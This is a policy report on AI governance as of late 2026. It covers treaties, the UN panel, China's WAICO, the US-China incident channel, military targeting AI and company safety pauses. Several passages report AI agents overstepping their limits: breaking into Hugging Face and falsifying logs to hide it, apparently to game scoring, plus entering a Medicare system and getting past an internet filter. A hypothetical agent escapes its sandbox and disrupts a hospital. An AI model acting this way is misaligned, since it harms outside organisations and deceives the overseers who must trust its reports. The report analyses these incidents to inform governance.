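The duties apply in full to public authorities. For private companies, each party may apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations in which the EU and Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU will meet its duties mainly through its AI Act.

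By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted in favour by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a three-month wait, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If all four came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest.

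The convention has separate exclusions for national defence and national security. Article 3 states that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. A party is also "not required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must still respect human rights law and its own democratic institutions. An intelligence agency can therefore be exempt from the convention's procedures but is still bound by the law on privacy and torture.

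The EU's AI Act is a regulation that binds companies and governments in 27 countries. It exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition system to a hospital, a police force and an army. The Act covers the hospital's and the police's versions, but not a version used only by the army. If the army later passes its version to the police, the Act applies from then on.

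The Act also places separate duties on makers of frontier models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the maker must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. No other group of governments shares binding rules on frontier models that are as demanding. The duties apply to a model on the European market even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether they apply to a model trained solely for a defence ministry, because the exemption mentions "systems" and the duties concern "models", but European governments would almost certainly claim that it was exempt.

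Governments have reasons besides secrecy for these exclusions. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states, and a court for human rights or consumer law is poorly placed to judge a missile-defence system. But the exclusions mean a European army could use a targeting system like the American Maven without following either text, though it would still have to obey international humanitarian law.

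The convention's third exclusion matters more for frontier safety. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Yet some serious incidents happen before release. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised was alarmed by a breach of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. A government could argue that the exception for testing brings such a case under the convention, but its drafters were probably thinking of trials on the public.

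### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. It limited both to the non-military domain.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for governments. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. The panel's job is to summarise existing research each year in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much as the UN's climate panel does.

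When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states, including Russia and China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues highlight its finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The panel said that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The chairs made no recommendations because they thought these would politicise the science.

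Much of this agrees with the International AI Safety Report. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups share a chair and draw on much of the same research. However, the UN's panel reaches governments that had no part in the summits.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that all 193 UN members could take part, 163 sent delegations, and there were more than 3,000 participants in all. The Dialogue's purpose is to exchange experience and look for common approaches, and it cannot adopt rules. Its written result is a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

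The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs found growing agreement: that AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity; that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; that human rights, and children above all, need protection; and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four deals with dangerous capabilities in frontier models, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's themes.

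The consultations before the meeting help to explain why. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This suggests that the US government was not the only cause of the change of subject at the summits.

The United States sent working-level officials. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House technology adviser, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for any sessions after that.

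### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote beneficial, safe and fair AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

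Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the 29 original signatories. None of the 29 was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

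China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (text of the decision in Beijing Daily, 2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*). Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November (Vesti, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, "Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted"). According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, the agreement enters into force on 26 November (*Россия стала соучредителем*, "Russia Became a Co-Founder"). But Klerk.ru gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two, so WAICO's legal status is uncertain. The organisation has nevertheless begun work, and its members held a first meeting in Beijing in November.

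WAICO plans to share technology and experience, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and training. Its published aims would not require members to test models or report accidents. At the Beijing meeting, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to chips and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official also condemned military AI, which he blamed for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab during the war with the United States and Israel.

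Western experts have mostly been dismissive. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that few African countries had joined. The first criticism fits what the organisation has published so far, but the second is wrong, because ten of the 29 founders were African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). An offer of training and free models may be more useful to a government without chips or engineers than a declaration on catastrophic risk.

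In an article before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). China also invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* ("China Invited the EU to Join an AI Alliance"), which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The EU had by then joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so membership of one does not yet rule out the other.

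## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Each government described the agreement in a few sentences of its account of a summit. By early December, neither government had announced a start date for the channel.

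### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and each side published its own account of the meeting. The two leaders still issued their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November.

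Trump's talks with Xi in 2026 began with trade. Their Beijing summit in May created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the May and September summits both contributed to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, but the texts that mention an AI communication channel date from September.

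By then, two accidents had given the two governments specific cases to discuss. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

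The July breach was more serious. VOA reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

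Neither accident involved China. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would have happened if agents had entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure instead. He found it unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The two governments discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported from a commerce ministry briefing. Bessent focused on the incident channel during the weekend before Xi's state visit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global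 Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would stay within the trade negotiations.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the two men already negotiate with each other regularly and report to their leaders. But neither runs his country's cyber defences, and a quarrel over tariffs could now delay talks on AI.

### The two texts of September

The United States and China have both announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published its fact sheet on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its summary the next day.

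The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and uses the term AI throughout its text. The two governments very probably mean the same systems, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human ability, and under that definition the forum would cover nothing that happened in 2026.

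The dates given for the next exchange also differ slightly. The White House said it would take place "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said in November.

The texts leave out most of what an official would need to know to use the channel. Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor who gave written comments to Agence France-Presse, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. He also asked who would staff each end of the channel. Berkowitz noted that the governments had not explained what kind of notice they would give each other, and EconoTimes wrote that they had not said what either should do after receiving a warning.

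Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them closely, while a high one may delay the warning until after the damage is done. Triolo's test therefore seems better for preventing a misunderstanding, provided that minor cases go to technical staff and not to ministers.

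Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The governments also plan a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News, but they have not explained how it would work alongside the AI channel.

China's negotiators seem to have known about these gaps. People involved on the Chinese side said they had had very little time in September and would take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?"), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposed that the two sides first agree what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents to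 report, how fast, what information to share and what should follow if one side failed to report.

### Did the November round take place?

Bessent described the American plan on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Either government could use a direct channel to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle alerts (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). China's public summary did not mention testing.

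Exchanging testing practices could help the channel work. If American and Chinese evaluators measured a model's hacking ability in similar ways, the two governments would be more likely to agree on how dangerous an escaped agent was. Chan suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information. But such an exchange would not oblige developers to test anything. In a Caixin article published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

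No public source confirms that the November round took place, who attended or what it produced. The only reported date, 27 November, comes from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, whose article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI Dialogue Opens") said both sides had confirmed the meeting but named no source. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting, on 19 November, led to the oral understanding on military decisions, but it was probably not the promised round, because on 24 November Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

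China's commerce ministry usually announces such meetings quickly. The new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry reported it on the 25th, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* ("China and the US Advance in Negotiations on Agricultural Trade"). If the AI round had gone ahead on the 27th, the ministry would probably have announced it by early December. The governments may have met without announcing it or postponed the round. Relations had worsened in the meantime over chips and an official American warning about doing business in China. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

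Some experts had expected little from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is training an agent over a weekend. The agent gets out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and uses a leaked password to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It overloads the server that holds prescriptions, so the doctors have to work on paper. The hospital's technicians can see only that the traffic comes from a data centre in Virginia.

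| Step | What would have to happen | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The company notices that the agent has escaped and stops it | No rule shared by the two countries |
| 2. Report | The company tells the US government | No general federal duty; a California law covers some incidents |
| 3. Decision | A US agency decides whether to warn China | No public threshold, and no agency publicly named |
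| 4. Warning | An American official contacts a Chinese one | No public contact point or deadline |
| 5. Disclosure | The official explains what the agent did | No agreed contents |
| 6. Response | China alerts the hospital and replies | No agreed procedure |
| 7. Review | Both sides study what went wrong | No agreed procedure |

The California law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report certain critical incidents to the state's emergency office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law does not require the state to notify China. Triolo said both countries would need national reporting systems of this kind before they could agree on when to notify each other. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperating with China first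 while the federal government moved more slowly.

Trouble could also arise if the victim of an attack learns of it before the developer of the AI responsible does. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so Beijing might know of an intrusion from an American address long before Washington did. Bessent described a channel through which a government warns about its own models, but in this situation China would need to ask first, and the United States would need someone on duty who could get an answer from the company.

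A useful warning would give the hospital the internet addresses the agent used, the time it entered, the password it had and the changes it made. It would not have to reveal how the model works. Even that information could be awkward to share if the agent had found a flaw in software that American hospitals also use, because the warning would reveal the flaw to China before anyone had fixed it. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Trump has said of American AI that he is "not looking to open it up" to China.

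China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could call it an accident too. The warning would be more credible if it arrived before the hospital raised the alarm and the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it would. The two governments could build this trust more easily over several small cases than in one emergency.

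### The hotline and the agreement on ships

Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the governments agreed to install a direct line for emergencies. They chose written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech and which translators can check. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, and operators tested the line constantly.

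The hotline agreement did not say which events required a message. American and Soviet leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war. This was a good use of the hotline, but it depended on Johnson judging that the Soviets could misread the flight.

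A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. The United States and China already have one between their defence ministries, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the more routine danger of American and Soviet warships shadowing each other closely. In 1967 the destroyer USS Walker had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required crews to keep far enough away from ships they were watching to avoid a collision, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Each government also had to announce dangerous exercises at sea several days in advance.

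Under the agreement, the navies also sent complaints and information through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review incidents. A captain who broke a rule could therefore expect his own admirals to hear about it. Because naval officers handled most cases, the governments could correct bad behaviour without a public quarrel. Serious incidents became less frequent, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

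Both navies also had reason to comply, since either could lose a ship in a collision. But the procedures couldn't settle a dispute over where ships had a right to sail. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied their right to pass through its waters.

An agreement on AI agents could copy several of these methods. The two governments could require companies to keep hacking tests off the open internet, name technical contacts who exchange reports of small incidents, and bring those contacts together once a year. The hard part would be identifying whose agent was involved, since an agent's origin can be hidden and it has no equivalent of a warship's flag. Because private companies control the agents, the rules would work only if each government could make its companies keep reliable records and hand them over quickly.

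Regular meetings between the American and Chinese armed forces have been less durable than those between the American and Soviet armed forces. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold talks on safety at sea. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

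## Have the non-binding agreements changed what states and companies do?

A voluntary agreement has changed conduct if signatories behaved differently afterwards, non-signatories did not change in the same way, and nothing else explains the difference better. By that test, the evidence is stronger for companies than for armed forces. Several AI companies published safety policies for the first time after the Seoul summit of 2024. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, armed forces expanded their use of AI whether or not their governments had signed an agreement.

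### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can finish an attack on their own after a person has picked the target. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after its radio link failed. The operator had chosen the tank, and software steered the last part of the flight. Such drones fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. McAuliffe says reliable numbers are unavailable, but reports suggest these drones are a small share of the millions of drones used so far.

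Establishing that a drone chose its own target is harder. The best-documented case is a Russian attack near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe AI made the final choice of target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia Is Testing Fully AI-Controlled Attack Drones, Ukraine Believes"), which cites the New York Times. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software then probably picked out propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other strikes contained small Nvidia computers but no communication antennas.

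A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but weaker evidence of who picked the target, because an operator could have loaded a picture of the station before launch. The finding also comes from one side in the war, although outside experts could check the wreckage.

Ukrainians make similar claims about their own weapons. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that AI drones had found and hit people without an operator in a test about two years earlier. McAuliffe reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said a drone had selected targets in Crimea without contact with a pilot. Both men had an interest in promoting Ukrainian technology. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thought operators would still be needed in the medium term, because a drone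 flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

Ukraine signed the declaration on military AI at A Coruña in February 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. Russia did not attend. Both countries are still moving towards more autonomous weapons because each jams the other's radio links, and a drone that needs a pilot fails when it loses its link. The declaration has had no visible effect on what Ukraine develops, although building such weapons doesn't violate it, since it affirms human responsibility without banning them.

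### Targeting software in Iran and Gaza

American officials have confirmed that AI helped to process targets in Iran. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he added. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that he did not name the tools. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a day after Cooper's remarks the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how Maven lets a commander identify a target and choose a weapon by clicking on a screen.

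The role of Anthropic's Claude is less well established. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, published by The News, repeats a Washington Post account based on three unnamed people familiar with Maven.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the first day's total of over 1,000 was ten times what had been possible before Maven.

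On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, but by 2026 the school had a playground and was walled off from the base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on an unreleased Pentagon investigation. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all later reviewed the target using the old classification.

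Accounts of the software's role differ. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later built tools to look for errors that human reviewers might have missed.

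The Israeli military has publicly described Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system used in Gaza, as a tool that recommends targets. Six unnamed intelligence officers made more serious allegations about another system, Lavender. They told the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database that analysts check against other sources.

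Israel had not joined the US-led political declaration of 2023 by the time 53 states had, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. The American and Israeli armed forces both use software to recommend targets, and both say that people decide. The public evidence is too thin to show whether American officers check recommendations more carefully than Israeli officers do. Under the declaration, states should train people to guard against automation bias, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, some American staff showed this bias.

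### The 2023 declaration and national policy

Much of the declaration describes what its supporters were already doing. The Pentagon had reissued its directive on autonomous weapons a month before the State Department launched the declaration, and NATO members had adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. An endorsing government could therefore comply without changing anything. There is little public evidence that governments adopted national policies because they had endorsed the declaration.

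The declaration led endorsing states to hold a plenary and set up working groups, which might have helped less experienced governments write their own policies. The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests that the REAIM summits could take over some of this training work.

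American policy then moved in the other direction. Just Security reports that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 limited constraints on AI to "any lawful use". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a plan to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. The New Indian Express reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

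In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new version anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. It also warns against relying too much on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

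In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. By December, the department was working to near-term deadlines for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

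The idea of an accountable chain of command, which is also in the declaration, has therefore survived, but armies had responsible commanders long before 2023. Where the administration wanted more freedom, the declaration did not constrain it.

### What the Seoul signatories published

Eight of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai), still had not published safety frameworks in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

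Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks aren't evidence that the summit worked. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on them. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI provide better evidence, because all four published their first frameworks in the days before the deadline. They may also have been preparing for European regulation or copying their rivals, but the timing suggests that the commitments at least affected when they published.

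There is no good comparison group, because almost every large Western developer signed. The Chinese signatories do show that signing alone was not enough.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and who is responsible for doing so. All the frameworks scored low. They acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that many frameworks do not link a model's capabilities to the harm it could do in the real world.

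Companies have also kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. The report cites a study in which they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some of that gap may be due to secrecy, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps attackers.

### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions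 to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) did add provisions for regular risk reports and outside reviews, which could reveal more than the old policy did. But under the Seoul commitments, Anthropic had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Dropping the pause pledge is hard to reconcile with that promise, and no institution had the authority to rule on whether the company had broken it. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

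Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work anyway. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports from Axios, Anadolu Agency, Press Trust of India and Reuters, all from 2026.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
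| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests; riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past an internet filter |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks |

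The timing suggests that the companies paused mainly because of the incidents. They had signed the Seoul commitments two years before and had trained many models since without comparable pauses. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation all became more likely after agents had entered other organisations' systems, so even a company with no safety policy might have stopped.

OpenAI's own framework probably played a part. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and it paused internal work on the model where stronger controls were not in place, according to Reuters. A threshold written down in advance gives staff an agreed reason to stop. But OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The company also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It classed Astra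 as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with restrictions on what the public version could do.

Anthropic's case shows that a company can pause without having promised to. It is weaker evidence about what the old pledge would have achieved, because halting some exercises for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a new model while rivals continue.

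### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Companies that join are expected to do four things:

1. Monitor their models for dangerous abilities, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems unintentionally.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
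3. Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them as well.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and receive both sets of findings.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. The accord has firmer terms on outside audits than those commitments, but it does not require companies to set risk thresholds or to stop if a model crosses one. It also does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign.

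Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The accord can't have caused the pauses, since OpenAI and Anthropic had announced them before the signing. A fair test of its effect would be whether the six companies publish what their auditors find, including bad results.

### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

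Defenders of voluntary agreements argue that these agreements give governments and companies shared terms that lawmakers can later make binding. Company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In California, where many of these companies are based, the promise to have a framework is now a legal duty, and large developers must publish one and follow it or risk a fine. The EU would probably have regulated AI anyway, since it proposed its Act in 2021, but the frameworks gave it practices to build on when it wrote the rules for frontier models.

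Something similar could happen with military AI. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The military would also log failures and near misses, which might have helped others learn from Minab. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. These rules build mainly on American policy, so they are weak evidence that the 2023 declaration had influence. The Pentagon has also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the systems.

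Critics argue that voluntary agreements take the place of law, because governments can cite a signing ceremony as proof that they have acted and companies can argue that their existing policies make rules unnecessary. The accord fits this description so far, although *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and other news reports note that its measures could later become law. Showing that the accord prevented a law is harder, because the administration opposed strict regulation before the accord existed. That opposition probably explains why the accord is voluntary.

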